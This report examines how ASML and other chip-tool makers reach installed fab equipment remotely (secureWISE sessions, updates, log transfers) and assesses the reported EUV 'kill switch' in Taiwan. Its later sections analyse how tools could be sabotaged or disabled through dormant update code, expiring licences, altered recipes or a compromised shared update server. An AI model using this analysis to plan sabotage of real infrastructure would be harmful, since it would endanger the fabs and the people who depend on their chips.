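# Remote access to chipmaking tools by ASML and other equipment vendors

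## Why chip factories depend on the makers of their tools

Remote access to chipmaking tools lets the companies that build the machines in chip factories connect to them after the sale to diagnose faults, guide repairs and update software. A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and its production and measuring machines are called tools. Most advanced tools come from a handful of companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, which usually continue to service the tools they sell. Some of this work requires an engineer at the tool, but some can be done over a network.

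The same few tool makers supply nearly every company that makes advanced chips, including the processors and memory used in AI data centres. A tool maker, or a government with authority over one, might therefore be able to stop production at factories it does not own, or even change the chips they make. How much it could do depends on what the tools do and how much support they need to keep working.

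### How a fab makes one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the fab repeats roughly the same cycle for each. ASML, a Dutch lithography company, divides the cycle into seven steps in the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report. A deposition tool lays a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. A coating tool covers the film with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography tool then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and projects a smaller image of it onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern. An etch tool uses reactive gases to remove the film where no resist protects it. On some layers the fab also bombards the wafer with ions to adjust its electrical properties, and at the end it strips off the remaining resist. Polishing tools flatten the surface dozens of times during production.

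Lithography comes in two main kinds. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools print most of a chip's layers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use a much shorter wavelength and print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, usually in a single exposure where DUV would need several.

Metrology tools measure the result, mainly overlay (the misalignment between one layer and the layer below) and line width. Errors in either can make a chip fail. Software uses the measurements to calculate a correction for each exposure and sends it back to the lithography tool. ASML sells both metrology and lithography tools, along with the software that connects them, and states that its lithography systems could not make today's smallest features without that software.

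At each step, a tool follows a stored set of settings called a recipe. An etch recipe might set the gases, their pressure, the electrical power and the duration. A lithography recipe includes the light dose, focus and alignment corrections. Engineers spend months finding settings that work, and the acceptable range around them, called the process window, is narrow. Castellano (2026), in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, counts more than 700 steps over three months to finish a wafer, while ASML gives a figure of up to six months.

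Mistakes are expensive at that pace. Castellano puts the price of a TSMC 3-nanometre wafer at about $21,760, so a process fault that ruins a standard cassette of 25 wafers costs about $544,000. Fabs therefore have a strong commercial reason to watch their tools closely, whatever they think about sabotage.

### Why the tools need constant service

Production wears tools out. The plasma in an etch chamber eats into the chamber's own parts, and films build up on the walls of a deposition chamber. An EUV tool makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the debris gradually dulls the mirror that collects the light. A tool's behaviour drifts well before a part fails, and at the leading edge even a slight drift matters. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes tolerances often smaller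 than an atom. Small deviations in alignment, temperature, vibration or cleanliness lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The paper examines what a Chinese company could learn from a smuggled EUV tool, and lists maintenance among the capabilities the company would not gain just by having the tool.

The tools' software also needs attention, because control programs have faults that only show up in production. Makers also routinely sell upgrades that change how installed tools work. In 2025, ASML upgraded EUV tools in its customers' fabs to process 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model.

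A fab's relationship with a toolmaker can last decades. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Its PAS 5500 line dates from the early 1990s, and the company has a programme to keep those machines running until at least 2035. This involves redesigning electronics that suppliers no longer make and recovering lost documentation as experienced engineers retire. Even ASML has to reverse-engineer parts of its own old machines, and a fab without the drawings would find that harder.

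Service revenue gives some measure of this dependence. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading installed tools, a quarter of its total sales, according to its finance chief, Roger Dassen, in MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML attributes that year's 26.2% growth in service and upgrade revenue to more tools in the field, heavier use by some customers and more EUV upgrades. Applied Materials, the largest American tool maker, earns more than two thirds of its core service revenue from subscriptions, so many of its customers have committed to ongoing help rather than calling only when something breaks.

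These sums measure what fabs spend on service, not how long they could run without it. Large chipmakers have their own maintenance engineers, and part of ASML's figure pays for upgrades that a fab could forgo. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on tool sales to China, that chipmakers cannot keep their production lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with the tool makers. That is a weaker claim than saying the lines would stop.

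### Who makes the tools

Five companies dominate the market for chipmaking tools. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes mainly lithography tools. Three of the others are American. Applied Materials sells tools for most steps other than lithography and resist coating, Lam Research concentrates on etch, deposition and cleaning, and KLA makes inspection and measuring tools. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells tools for coating, developing, etch, deposition and cleaning, and has shipped more than 100,000 of them, according to Envalith, which summarises company results.

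The committee estimated that the five together hold 80–85% of the market. Castellano's totals in *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test* (2026) imply a lower share, about 71% of 2025 sales for the five largest makers combined, with ASML at 23.0%, Applied Materials at 17.9%, Lam at 11.2% and KLA at 8.2%. Analysts disagree about what to count. Castellano puts the 2025 market at $116.9 billion, Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* at $129 billion, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, which also counts equipment for testing chips, at $136.2 billion. Yole Group and TechInsights nonetheless name the same five leaders.

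Market share in a single manufacturing step matters more to a fab than share of the whole equipment market, because an etch tool cannot do the job of a lithography tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated 2024 shares by step and by suppliers' home country from revenue that companies reported to TechInsights. The table shows these shares alongside the more recent company figures.

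| Step | Share of worldwide sales | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography, all kinds | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 2025 | TechInsights |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron 91% | 2025 | Envalith |
| Dry etch | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| Deposition | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
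| Polishing | US 60% | 2024 | CSET |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA 73.8%, Applied Materials 9.8% | 2025 | Castellano |

EUV lithography is the clearest example of a step with only one supplier, ASML. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with ASML in older lithography but do not sell EUV tools. Gilli and colleagues see no current alternative to ASML's machines for chips at 5 nanometres and below. The Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with DUV tools by printing several patterns on the same layer. This method costs more, produces more defects and becomes less competitive as features shrink.

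Tokyo Electron's dominance is less well known. It has a 91% share of the market for tools that coat wafers before lithographic exposure and develop them afterwards, so most of the world's patterned layers depend on its machines too. Envalith also credits the company with the whole market for one etch step, which removes material evenly in every direction, in making gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the newest design, the controlling electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current. In metrology, KLA has rivals, but the nearest is less than a seventh of its size.

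Fabs have more choice of supplier for deposition and most etching, where they can buy from Applied Materials, Lam or Tokyo Electron, but much of that choice is between US companies. A fab that switched from Lam to Applied Materials would still depend on a supplier subject to the US government. US companies hold 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition tools and 78% for chemical vapour deposition tools, which are two of the main types used to lay down films.

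Even where a fab has a choice of suppliers, it cannot switch quickly. Once a chipmaker has adopted a tool as its "process of record" for a step, it has tuned the recipe, and often the neighbouring steps, to that tool. To replace the tool, it must repeat the tuning and prove that the chips still work. Replacements may also be hard to find. Shilov (2026) reported in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that ASML's output is not expected to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that customers were already trying to secure orders for 2030.

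### The same suppliers in every leading fab

Taiwan's TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung and Intel make their own chips and also offer foundry services. SK Hynix and Micron make memory, including the stacked high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. heise online's *Lithography systems* names all five among ASML's customers. Morningstar's short investor profiles, *Lam Research Corp* and *Tokyo Electron Ltd*, list each toolmaker's leading customers.

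| Tool maker | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SK Hynix | Micron | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | heise online |
| Lam Research | yes | yes | yes | not named | yes | Morningstar |
| Tokyo Electron | yes | yes | yes | yes | not named | Morningstar |

The two gaps probably mean little, because Morningstar gives examples of big customers, not complete lists. Tokyo Electron has 91% of the coating and developing market, so any memory maker would find it hard to avoid. Customer lists for KLA and Applied Materials are missing here, but their market shares suggest that they are also widely used. KLA has almost three quarters of the world's metrology and inspection sales, so it probably supplies all five.

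Chipmakers also share a supplier for some of their newest equipment. Intel bought the first of ASML's High-NA EUV tools designed for mass production, which print finer detail than earlier EUV tools. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that SK Hynix has one too.

### Four powers over a tool

"Access" to a tool can mean very different things, and evidence that a maker has one power over a fab is little evidence that it has another.

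The mildest power a toolmaker can have is to see a tool's data: sensor readings, fault codes, wafer counts, and sometimes recipes and measurements. The maker needs only log files sent by the fab or a remote session, which lets its engineer view or operate the tool for a limited time. This takes only routine skill, because support engineers read such data every day. The maker would need to act secretly only if it took more than the fab had agreed to share. The danger is mainly commercial, since a supplier to several competitors could learn how each of them runs its process and how much it produces. The data would also help anyone planning more serious harm.

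A toolmaker can withhold service without any access to the factory's machines, simply by not sending engineers, parts or software. This takes no special skill or secrecy, and either the company's managers or its government can order it. A firewall doesn't protect against it, but stocks of spare parts and well-trained local staff give some protection, because the harm builds gradually as parts wear and settings drift.

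Disabling a tool remotely means stopping it with a command, an update or an expiring permission. A command works only if the tool is connected at the time, and an update works only if the fab installs it. An expiring permission, such as a software licence that the maker must renew, would require neither a connection nor a new installation, because it would already be in the tool when the connection was cut. The maker's programmers would have the skill to use any of these methods, but an outsider would have to learn an unfamiliar system or steal the maker's credentials. The method has to stay secret only until it is used, because operators notice at once when a tool stops. According to a 2024 press report, ASML could remotely disable its EUV tools in Taiwan.

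Alteration, in which the tool keeps running but makes different, weaker or faulty chips, is by far the hardest to carry out. It requires changing a recipe, the control software or the measurements in a way that survives later calibrations and updates. A crude alteration, one that lowers yield or shortens the life of the chips, takes good knowledge of the tool and some knowledge of the fab's process. Changing what a particular chip does would also require knowledge of its design, which the chip designer and the foundry have but the tool maker normally does not. The change also has to go unnoticed for weeks or months, despite metrology, electrical tests and scrutiny by engineers whose fab loses half a million dollars with every bad cassette of wafers.

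Measurement tools from a separate company make alteration harder still, since KLA's tools could reveal a fault in ASML's. That protection is weaker where one company supplies both kinds of tool. A fab that used only ASML's products to print its layers and to measure and correct overlay would have no independent measurement of overlay.

A dishonest employee, or an intruder who has broken into the maker's support network, could do any of the four without the company's approval, using whatever access the maker has. Withholding service is a partial exception, because one employee can delay a repair but cannot easily stop the company's deliveries.

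### Trust points, and why a second foundry may not help

A trust point is a party whose honesty and security others must rely on because they cannot fully check its work. A foundry is a trust point for the companies that design chips, because a designer sends it a file and gets back chips with billions of parts, far too many to examine one by one. A tool maker can be a trust point for the foundry, which cannot inspect every line of code in a lithography tool. A supplier can also be a bottleneck without being a trust point. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is a bottleneck because it is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively cease to operate if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Zeiss would be a trust point only to the extent that nobody could verify what the optics do.

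A chip buyer worried about one foundry can split its orders between two. If one stops, the other can keep producing, and if someone has tampered with one foundry's chips, comparing them with the other's may reveal it. Both benefits depend on the two foundries failing independently.

Extra foundries protect much less against a total failure if they all depend on the same tool maker. If each foundry has a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that two both fail is one in 10,000, and the chance that three all fail is one in a million. Now suppose that they share a tool maker with a 0.1% chance of a failure that stops all its customers. If *p* is the chance of failure for each foundry, *s* the chance for the supplier and *n* the number of foundries, the chance that all the foundries fail is *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ. For two foundries, that is about one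 in 910, eleven times higher than without the shared supplier. A third foundry lowers it only to about one in 1,000, and adding more can never bring it below *s*. These figures are invented, but whatever the values, the shared supplier accounts for nearly all the remaining risk once the foundries are fairly safe individually.

The formula assumes that a failure at the supplier reaches every customer, which is more realistic for some of the supplier's powers than for others. It fits service withdrawal well, because a single decision or government order can cover every fab the supplier serves. It fits a remote disable only if the fabs have comparable connections or run software containing the same mechanism. It fits alteration worst, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel use different recipes on different product designs. A subtle change that went unnoticed in one fab might ruin wafers in another,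 so an attacker would have to redo much of the work for each.

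## What company documents show about remote connections and updates

A tool maker's control over an installed tool depends partly on what its engineers can reach over a network. Tool makers, and the companies that sell them network links, describe these connections in product pages, conference slides, patents and job adverts. Much of this is sales material, but it explains in some detail how a connection works and what can be sent over it.

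### From the tool to the support centre

Every tool contains a computer that runs the control software and stores recipes and logs. These computers mostly use ordinary operating systems. *Data sharing and networking system for integrated remote tool access* (Perry, 2008), a patent that the Florida company ILS Technology filed in 2003, lists Windows, Linux and several kinds of Unix.

Inside the fab, a central production system called the host controls what each tool runs. It uses GEM (Generic Equipment Model), a standard from the trade association SEMI. GEM defines the messages for selecting a recipe, starting or stopping a run and reporting alarms. Another SEMI standard, EDA (Equipment Data Acquisition), supplies detailed sensor readings to other programs and carries no production commands. Someone who could send GEM messages to a tool could therefore do much more than someone who could only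 read its EDA data. PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* describes both standards as "never built with security in mind". PDF Solutions, an American software company, sells secure connections to fabs, so it has a commercial interest in saying this.

In Perry's design, an engineer outside the fab connects to gateway servers in a buffer zone between firewalls, never directly to the tool. The gateway collects data from the tool using SECS and HSMS, the message formats that underlie GEM. A separate program on the tool's computer transmits the computer's screen.

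Outside the fab, a private network connects tool makers and fabs through a hub. Each tool maker and each fab needs only one link to the hub, so 100 tool makers and 190 fabs need 290 links in all. Without the hub, each tool maker would need a separate link to every fab it serves, which could mean 19,000 links.

Engineers at the tool maker's support centre, at the other end of the connection, sometimes help someone else operate the tool instead of operating it themselves. ASML's *Global support center engineer*, a job advert for the group that supports YieldStar metrology tools, gives the main task as remote diagnostic help for ASML's own customer-support staff. The person at the keyboard in the fab may therefore also work for the tool maker.

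ILS later became part of Telit, which sold a remote-access network called secureWISE to PDF Solutions in 2025. The names "Service Net" and "Remote Tool Operation" appear in both the Perry patent and current accounts of secureWISE, so the patent probably describes an early version of the network. The system may have changed considerably since then.

### One remote session, step by step

A session usually starts when the tool raises an alarm or the tool maker's monitoring software detects drift before the operators notice. The fab can already limit the data it shares at this point. Perry describes filters that control which readings each person sees and can prevent a tool maker from combining data from several tools. Tool makers can use filters too. In one of his examples, the fab's staff see only whether a temperature is "high" or "low", because the tool maker wants to keep the exact figure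 secret.

The tool maker's engineer then asks to connect. The hub blocks the request if the tool maker does not have permission to reach that fab. Otherwise, the fab's server checks the engineer's identity and permissions. Both the network's operator and the fab can therefore refuse a connection.

A senior administrator at the fab sets those permissions. For each session, the administrator chooses which people, tools and functions to include, and whether visitors can operate the tool or only watch. The administrator can refuse any of these, but can also delegate the job, even to an employee of the tool maker, which could then approve its own access.

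Before a remote engineer takes control, an operator at the tool must give final approval. ASML still uses a similar check. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a presentation by an ASML system engineer, lists two kinds of screen sharing: control "upon operator approval", and viewing, for which it states no such condition.

Once in control, the engineer can use the tool's screen almost as if standing in front of it, and the two sides can exchange typed messages. Perry's design allows only one remote user to operate a tool at a time. The administrator can end the session, but an operator who approved it would need to understand what the engineer is doing to spot a harmful change.

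Engineers can also send commands without using the tool's screen. Abegglen (2025) says in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, a presentation for PDF Solutions, that secureWISE restricts these commands to an approved list. Gerhardt similarly mentions "authorized commands". Neither gives the list or identifies who writes it. Its contents matter because a status check adds little to the ability to see a tool's data, but a restart command would let the engineer interrupt production.

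Log files go first to a staging area, a secure server inside the fab, and then to the tool maker. The administrator can hide files by name or location, and so could hand over fault logs while withholding recipes.

Updates to the tool also pass through the staging area. The administrator decides which types of file can go to the tool, when they go and where on its disk they are stored, and can block a transfer while the tool is in the wrong state. Before replacing a file, the system saves a copy, which the administrator can restore if the tool stops working properly.

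Finally, the system records who connected, what they did and when. Abegglen adds that secureWISE can capture and replay sessions. By the time the fab reviews these records, it is too late to block the session, but it can withdraw the engineer's permission for future ones. The log is more useful for checking people than software, because it would show that an engineer sent a file but not what the code in that file might do weeks later.

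### secureWISE, a network most large fabs share

PDF Solutions (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would buy secureWISE for $130 million and completed the purchase in March. secureWISE consists mainly of a private network called ServiceNet, which links tool makers and fabs, and a server at each fab that identifies users, enforces their permissions and records what they do. PDF Solutions encrypts the traffic twice, once across the network link and again between the two ends of each exchange.

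Abegglen lists functions that closely match Perry's: sharing or controlling a tool's desktop, running approved commands, collecting logs, and sending updates for a tool's operating system or applications. Some transfers need nobody present. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* describes a scheduler that can collect logs every day from all of a tool maker's machines worldwide. The scheduler can also send new antivirus definitions to the tools, so some unattended transfers change what is on them.

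The size of the network is hard to establish because the company's own figures are inconsistent. The table compares figures from its purchase announcement, Abegglen's slides, and PDF Solutions' *Annual Highlights 2025* (2026) and *secureWISE Data Sheet*.

| Document | Sites | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| PDF Solutions, announcement, February 2025 | over 190 chip fabs | over 100 |
| Abegglen, slides, December 2025 | over 300 "manufacturing locations" | over 100 |
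| PDF Solutions, annual highlights, 2026 | over 300 "manufacturing integration points" | over 50 |
| PDF Solutions, data sheet, undated | nearly all 300-millimetre production fabs | over 50 |

The rise from 190 to 300 in ten months probably reflects a broader count more than new fabs. The lower figure covers only chip fabs, while Abegglen's total includes companies that package and test finished chips and may also include the "numerous solar and chemical plants" that the February announcement mentions separately. Some of the growth could be real, but PDF Solutions does not explain the difference and has also called all 300 sites "fabs". The February 2025 figure is therefore safer for chip fabs. The difference between the two counts of tool makers has no obvious explanation.

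The data totals are also hard to reconcile. The February announcement put traffic at "multiple petabytes" a year, while Abegglen called the total transferred "exabyte-scale". An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, so to reach one, the network would have needed to average 50 petabytes a year for 20 years.

Coverage of the largest fabs matters more than the total number of sites. Leading-edge fabs use 300-millimetre wafers. PDF Solutions said in February 2025 that secureWISE was in more than 90% of the world's 300-millimetre fabs, and later told investors that it was available in "virtually all" of them (PDF Solutions, 2026). If these figures are roughly right, competing chipmakers share a network supplier as well as toolmakers.

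This may make PDF Solutions another company whose security the fabs depend on. It maintains the servers inside the fabs, including their operating systems, virus definitions and PDF Solutions software. An intruder who took over that update process could try to weaken the access checks at many fabs at once, although each fab's firewalls and tool controls would still limit the damage. PDF Solutions advertises a function that copies recipes from an editing server to active tools, so some fabs may also use the same servers in production. The company also makes eProbe inspection machines, which it has a contract to supply to a foundry and plans to support over secureWISE.

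Abegglen advertises more than 20 years of "zero-breach architecture". This is the seller's own claim, and he does not define a breach or explain how the company would know that none had occurred. The network is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification audits check a company's security procedures but cannot prove that nobody has ever broken in.

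According to Abegglen, Intel is standardising on secureWISE and introducing it worldwide. He asks suppliers that want remote connections at Intel to contact him, and offers them three packages. A single route would let Intel apply the same rules to all its suppliers and monitor them in one place, but it would also make a flaw in that route more serious.

In the same presentation, Abegglen complains that the industry has treated remote access as impossible for more than 20 years. He lists the objections he wants to overcome: remote access is unsafe, security policies forbid it, and only "a few privileged OEMs" (original equipment manufacturers, here the tool makers) can have it. His complaint can be consistent with a network that reaches nearly every large fab, because a fab can install a secureWISE server for one important supplier and keep the others out.

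The number of connected tools supports this explanation. Abegglen counts "tens of thousands" of connected tools across all tool makers. *Subscription Services Provide Increased Value to Chipmakers* (Read, 2022) reports that Applied Materials alone had about 42,500 systems installed in 2022. Tokyo Electron has shipped more than 100,000. Some of those machines are no longer in use, and some fabs may connect them by other routes. Even so, secureWISE seems to reach most large fabs but only a minority of the industry's tools.

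### How updates reach a tool

ASML sends software updates over its customer connections. Its job advert *Customer Connectivity Architect* (2024) gives these updates and performance data as examples of what travels between the company and its customers, and lists "remote machine management" as a service.

Fabs that do not allow a connection have to receive updates some other way. Abegglen lists USB drives, email attachments and unofficial network links among the alternatives to secureWISE, and considers them riskier. He is selling secureWISE, but his concern about USB drives is reasonable because they can bypass both the gateway's checks and its log.

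A fab that refuses remote access still runs the tool maker's code. If a field engineer installs an upgrade from a drive, the tool runs the same program as it would if the upgrade had come over the network. Staying offline prevents the tool maker from sending live commands and lets the fab control when updates are installed.

The companies do not explain who starts the installation after they send an update, whether the fab tries the update on one tool first, or whether the fab can inspect the code. Because ruined wafers are expensive, a careful fab would test the update on one tool before changing the rest, but this is an inference from the fab's incentives.

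The gateway's protections work better against accidents and outside attackers than against a dishonest tool maker. secureWISE scans files in both directions and quarantines any malicious code it detects. The scan could catch an infected file, but it would probably miss a harmful instruction in an otherwise genuine update, because the instruction need not resemble any known virus. An earlier version can be restored, but that would not repair wafers the tool processed while the update was installed.

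### What the five largest tool makers publish

ASML has used secureWISE since 2005, and Gerhardt says the system supports all ASML tools. SEMI's *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a short biography, says that ASML began looking for a remote connection in 1999 and credits an ASML support engineer with introducing secureWISE to customers in 2005 or 2006. ASML also has its own connectivity staff. Its *Service manager Customer Connectivity* (2025) describes remote tool operation and scheduled file transfers from ASML offices around the world, on platforms provided by suppliers. ASML therefore seems to run its own support services over a network it buys from another company, though its arrangements with some customers may differ.

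Gerhardt says lithography tools need performance monitoring 24 hours a day. The amount of data they produce has tripled in ten years. Customers have good reason to share this data because, according to ASML's *Customer support*, a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute.

**Applied Materials** publishes the most about what customers can decline. In 2020, Farah, a product-line director at the company, explained that a service agreement normally includes a server in the fab that collects readings from the tools' sensors. The customer controls access to the server. A separate option, Remote Connectivity, lets Applied's specialists take part remotely, but the two sides identify and authorise those specialists at the start of the agreement. The customer is responsible for the passwords.

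A customer that declines remote access still gets help from local engineers. Farah presents remote access as a way to solve problems faster and does not indicate that Applied's tools need it to run. Read likewise describes remote connections as a benefit for subscribers, so Applied's 42,500 installed systems may include some that are not connected.

**Tokyo Electron** says more than Applied about what its engineers do once they connect. In *Smart Manufacturing And Advanced Technical Service*, a Semiconductor Engineering interview from the coronavirus pandemic, service executive Eyal Shekel said that staff who could not travel used secure remote connections to read the tools' parameters and logs "or to change set-up". At one European site, this and other remote methods helped a local team put a tool into production without major delays. Changing a tool's set-up gives engineers more control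 than reading its data, but Shekel does not specify which settings they changed or who approved the changes.

In *Enabling Autonomous Smart Fabs*, a sponsored article, **Lam Research** manager Dover complains that older fab systems often keep only 10–20% of a tool's wafer logs. Lam wants all of the data, including process settings, calibration data and alarms. Dover writes that customers "retain control of their data", but he does not discuss whether Lam's engineers can operate tools from outside the fab.

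*AI Models in the FAB* (Esbenshade, 2021), a set of **KLA** slides, describes an "air gapped" fab environment, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. KLA therefore lets customers train its defect-recognition software inside the fab. This is some evidence of isolation, but it need not contradict the figures for secureWISE, because a fab could well keep its inspection tools offline while allowing ASML to connect to its lithography tools.

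On its service pages, KLA emphasises people and parts. It advertises more than 3,000 field engineers and does not mention remote sessions. Even tools isolated from the outside world can depend on a shared server. KLA says one failed server can affect every tool connected to it, and the company has trained specialist engineers to repair these servers quickly.

Smaller suppliers offer customers similar choices. Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, provides remote support through secureWISE or another secure network. In *Service and support options for semiconductor equipment*, Thermo Fisher Scientific promises customers that they can inspect the data they share and stop sharing it at any time.

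### What a particular fab allows

These documents are good evidence of the functions that companies offer, but not of which functions a particular fab has switched on. Two fabs could have the same ASML tools and secureWISE server, yet one might allow only a daily transfer of logs while the other allowed remote control and software updates. An outsider would need to see the permissions on each fab's server, its list of approved commands, the names of anyone with delegated authority, and the service contract to tell the two apart.

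The biggest gap is TSMC's rules for remote access, which none of the tool makers or network companies discussed here describes. If secureWISE is in nearly every 300-millimetre fab, TSMC probably has it in at least some of its own, but that would not show whether ASML's engineers can control a tool there or send it an update. There is equally little information about Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and the account of Intel's plans comes from its supplier.

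Statements that customers control access apply mainly to the connection. They do not rule out a function already in the tool's software that could disable it, such as an expiring permission. ASML's slides and job adverts describe no way to shut down a tool remotely, but the company would have little reason to mention one there, so the omission is weak evidence against the press report that ASML can disable its EUV tools in Taiwan.

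## Press reports and official statements on disabling EUV machines remotely

The claim that ASML can switch off its most advanced machines remotely rests mainly on one news article. Bloomberg published it in May 2024, the week Taiwan inaugurated Lai Ching-te as president, and the Taipei Times and the Bangkok Post ran versions of it. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Nobody has published a technical description of how they would do it. In 2026, a dispute over whether one of the machines had reached China revealed more about ASML's ability to monitor the machines than about its ability to stop them.

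### What Bloomberg reported

Two people told Bloomberg that US officials had privately raised the danger of a Chinese attack on Taiwan with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so an invasion could cut off the supply. It could also give China control of the machines. Two other people said that when the Dutch government met with ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They added that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks better.

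Bloomberg applied the claim only to ASML's EUV machines, not to DUV tools or other companies' equipment. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other chipmaker.

According to the sources, EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and as part of that work ASML can remotely force a shut-off that "would act as a kill switch". That phrase describes the effect of the shut-off, which could come from either a function ASML wrote for the purpose or ordinary service access that lets an engineer stop a machine and keep it stopped.

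Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council, the US Department of Defense and the Commerce Department did not answer emails. This is little evidence for or against a remote shut-off, since a company would not want to describe one it had, and might not mind if China believed in one it lacked.

Two people's accounts are reasonable evidence that ASML gave the assurance, but weaker evidence that a shut-off would work in wartime. Bloomberg did not say whether either person had attended the meeting or knew the machines well, and it did not mention any test of the shut-off. ASML also had a reason to sound confident, because the US government was already pressing the Netherlands to restrict its exports.

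The sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so ASML might not need a switch to disable them. Some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can access their own machines' systems. TSMC may therefore have its own way to disable the machines, which would explain why Bloomberg credited both companies with that ability.

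Even the two syndicated versions differ. The Taipei Times wrote that the companies "have ways to disable" the machines, while the Bangkok Post opened with "Plans are in place". A plan implies that someone has decided who gives the order and when, but neither version describes such a plan.

### How other outlets changed the story

Retellings in heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*, DatacenterDynamics and TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) all credit Bloomberg but change its wording.

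| Detail | Bloomberg | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who received ASML's assurance | Dutch officials | The US government (heise) |
| What ASML has | An ability to shut off its EUV machines, linked to servicing and updates | A kill switch that it "installed" in a machine sold to TSMC (DatacenterDynamics) |
| How the shut-off would work | No details | Through software updates (TNW) |
| Who ran the simulations | The Netherlands | ASML (DatacenterDynamics) |

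The most misleading change is the claim that a switch was "installed." This implies that ASML deliberately chose to add one to a machine already in a fab, with or without TSMC's agreement, whereas Bloomberg described a standing ability that came with normal support.

DatacenterDynamics also wrote about a single machine, while Bloomberg wrote about the whole EUV line. A switch in one Taiwanese machine would affect only TSMC, but if the whole line has one, the EUV machines at Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron probably do too, even though the officials were asking about Taiwan.

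heise's version would suggest that the United States had some say in using the shut-off, which Bloomberg did not report. heise also read the story's publication as a warning to China. This is plausible, and it is another reason for caution, because a threat can deter an invader whether or not the switch works.

ASML says on its website that embedded programs with "millions of lines of code" control its lithography systems, and TNW thought it not unlikely that one of those lines contained a kill switch. The length of a program is not evidence of this. ASML again declined to comment when TNW asked about the claim, and TNW acknowledged that it was uncertain whether the company could disable the machines remotely.

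### What TSMC's chairman said about a seized fab

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that a military invasion would leave the factory "non-operable". CNN broadcast the interview in 2022, although the Taipei Times dates it to September 2023.

Liu's reason was that the factory depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything from materials and spare parts to software and diagnosis. He did not mention a shut-off switch. Bloomberg presented his words as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order, which makes them look like support for the shut-off claim. His words fit a withdrawal of service better, since a fab that lost its foreign suppliers would eventually stop even if nobody disabled its machines.

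### Four ways a shut-off could work

No mechanism has been made public, so the following is analysis. Four possible mechanisms fit at least part of Bloomberg's wording. They differ most in what would happen if the fab had lost its outside connections, which is likely in an invasion, since occupiers could cut them or fighting could damage them.

| Possible mechanism | Connection it needs | Could an isolated fab block it? | Could anyone undo it? |
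|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | A working link when ASML sends it | Yes, by disconnecting first | Probably, with a local restart, unless the command also erased software or data |
| Disabling update | A link, or a person who brings the file | Yes, by refusing the update, but not if an earlier one already contains the shut-off | Yes, if the fab has a clean earlier version |
| Expiring licence or key | None when it expires, but some way to deliver renewals before then | No, isolation could prevent the renewal | ASML could issue a new key, and others would have to defeat the check |
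| Refusal of the next service | None | No, though spare parts and trained staff would buy time | Yes, if ASML returned, after repairs and recalibration |

A shut-off that ASML can "remotely force" most plainly means that ASML can send a **stop command**. The company would have to send it before the fab lost its connection, perhaps before anyone knew whether the invasion would succeed. The remote sessions that ASML describes would be a poor way to do this, because an operator in the fab has to approve remote control. If ASML can force a stop, it must either have a way around that approval or expect TSMC's staff to cooperate.

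A simple stop would also be easy to reverse, since fabs halt and restart their machines for maintenance. An occupier's engineers might have months of physical access, so to keep a machine disabled, the command would need to delete something they could not easily rebuild, such as the control software or the machine's calibration data. ASML could later restore these if it had copies.

The machines might be disabled through an update, which would fit Bloomberg's mention of updates and is how TNW understood the article. However, an occupier could refuse an update sent during an invasion, unless the machine installs updates by itself.

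ASML could avoid this problem by including the shut-off code in a genuine update months or years earlier and leaving it dormant. Disconnecting the fab would then protect it only if the code needed a signal to activate. If the code activated after a period without contact, disconnecting the machine would trigger it. Going back to an earlier version would help only if that version did not contain the code.

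**An expiring licence or key** would work best in an invasion, because nobody in the Netherlands would have to send anything once the fighting began. Until then, ASML would renew it during normal support, over the network or through an engineer with a drive. This method fits the reported wording less well, because letting a permission lapse is not quite the same as forcing a shut-off. It would also be risky in peacetime, when one failed renewal could stop a machine during production.

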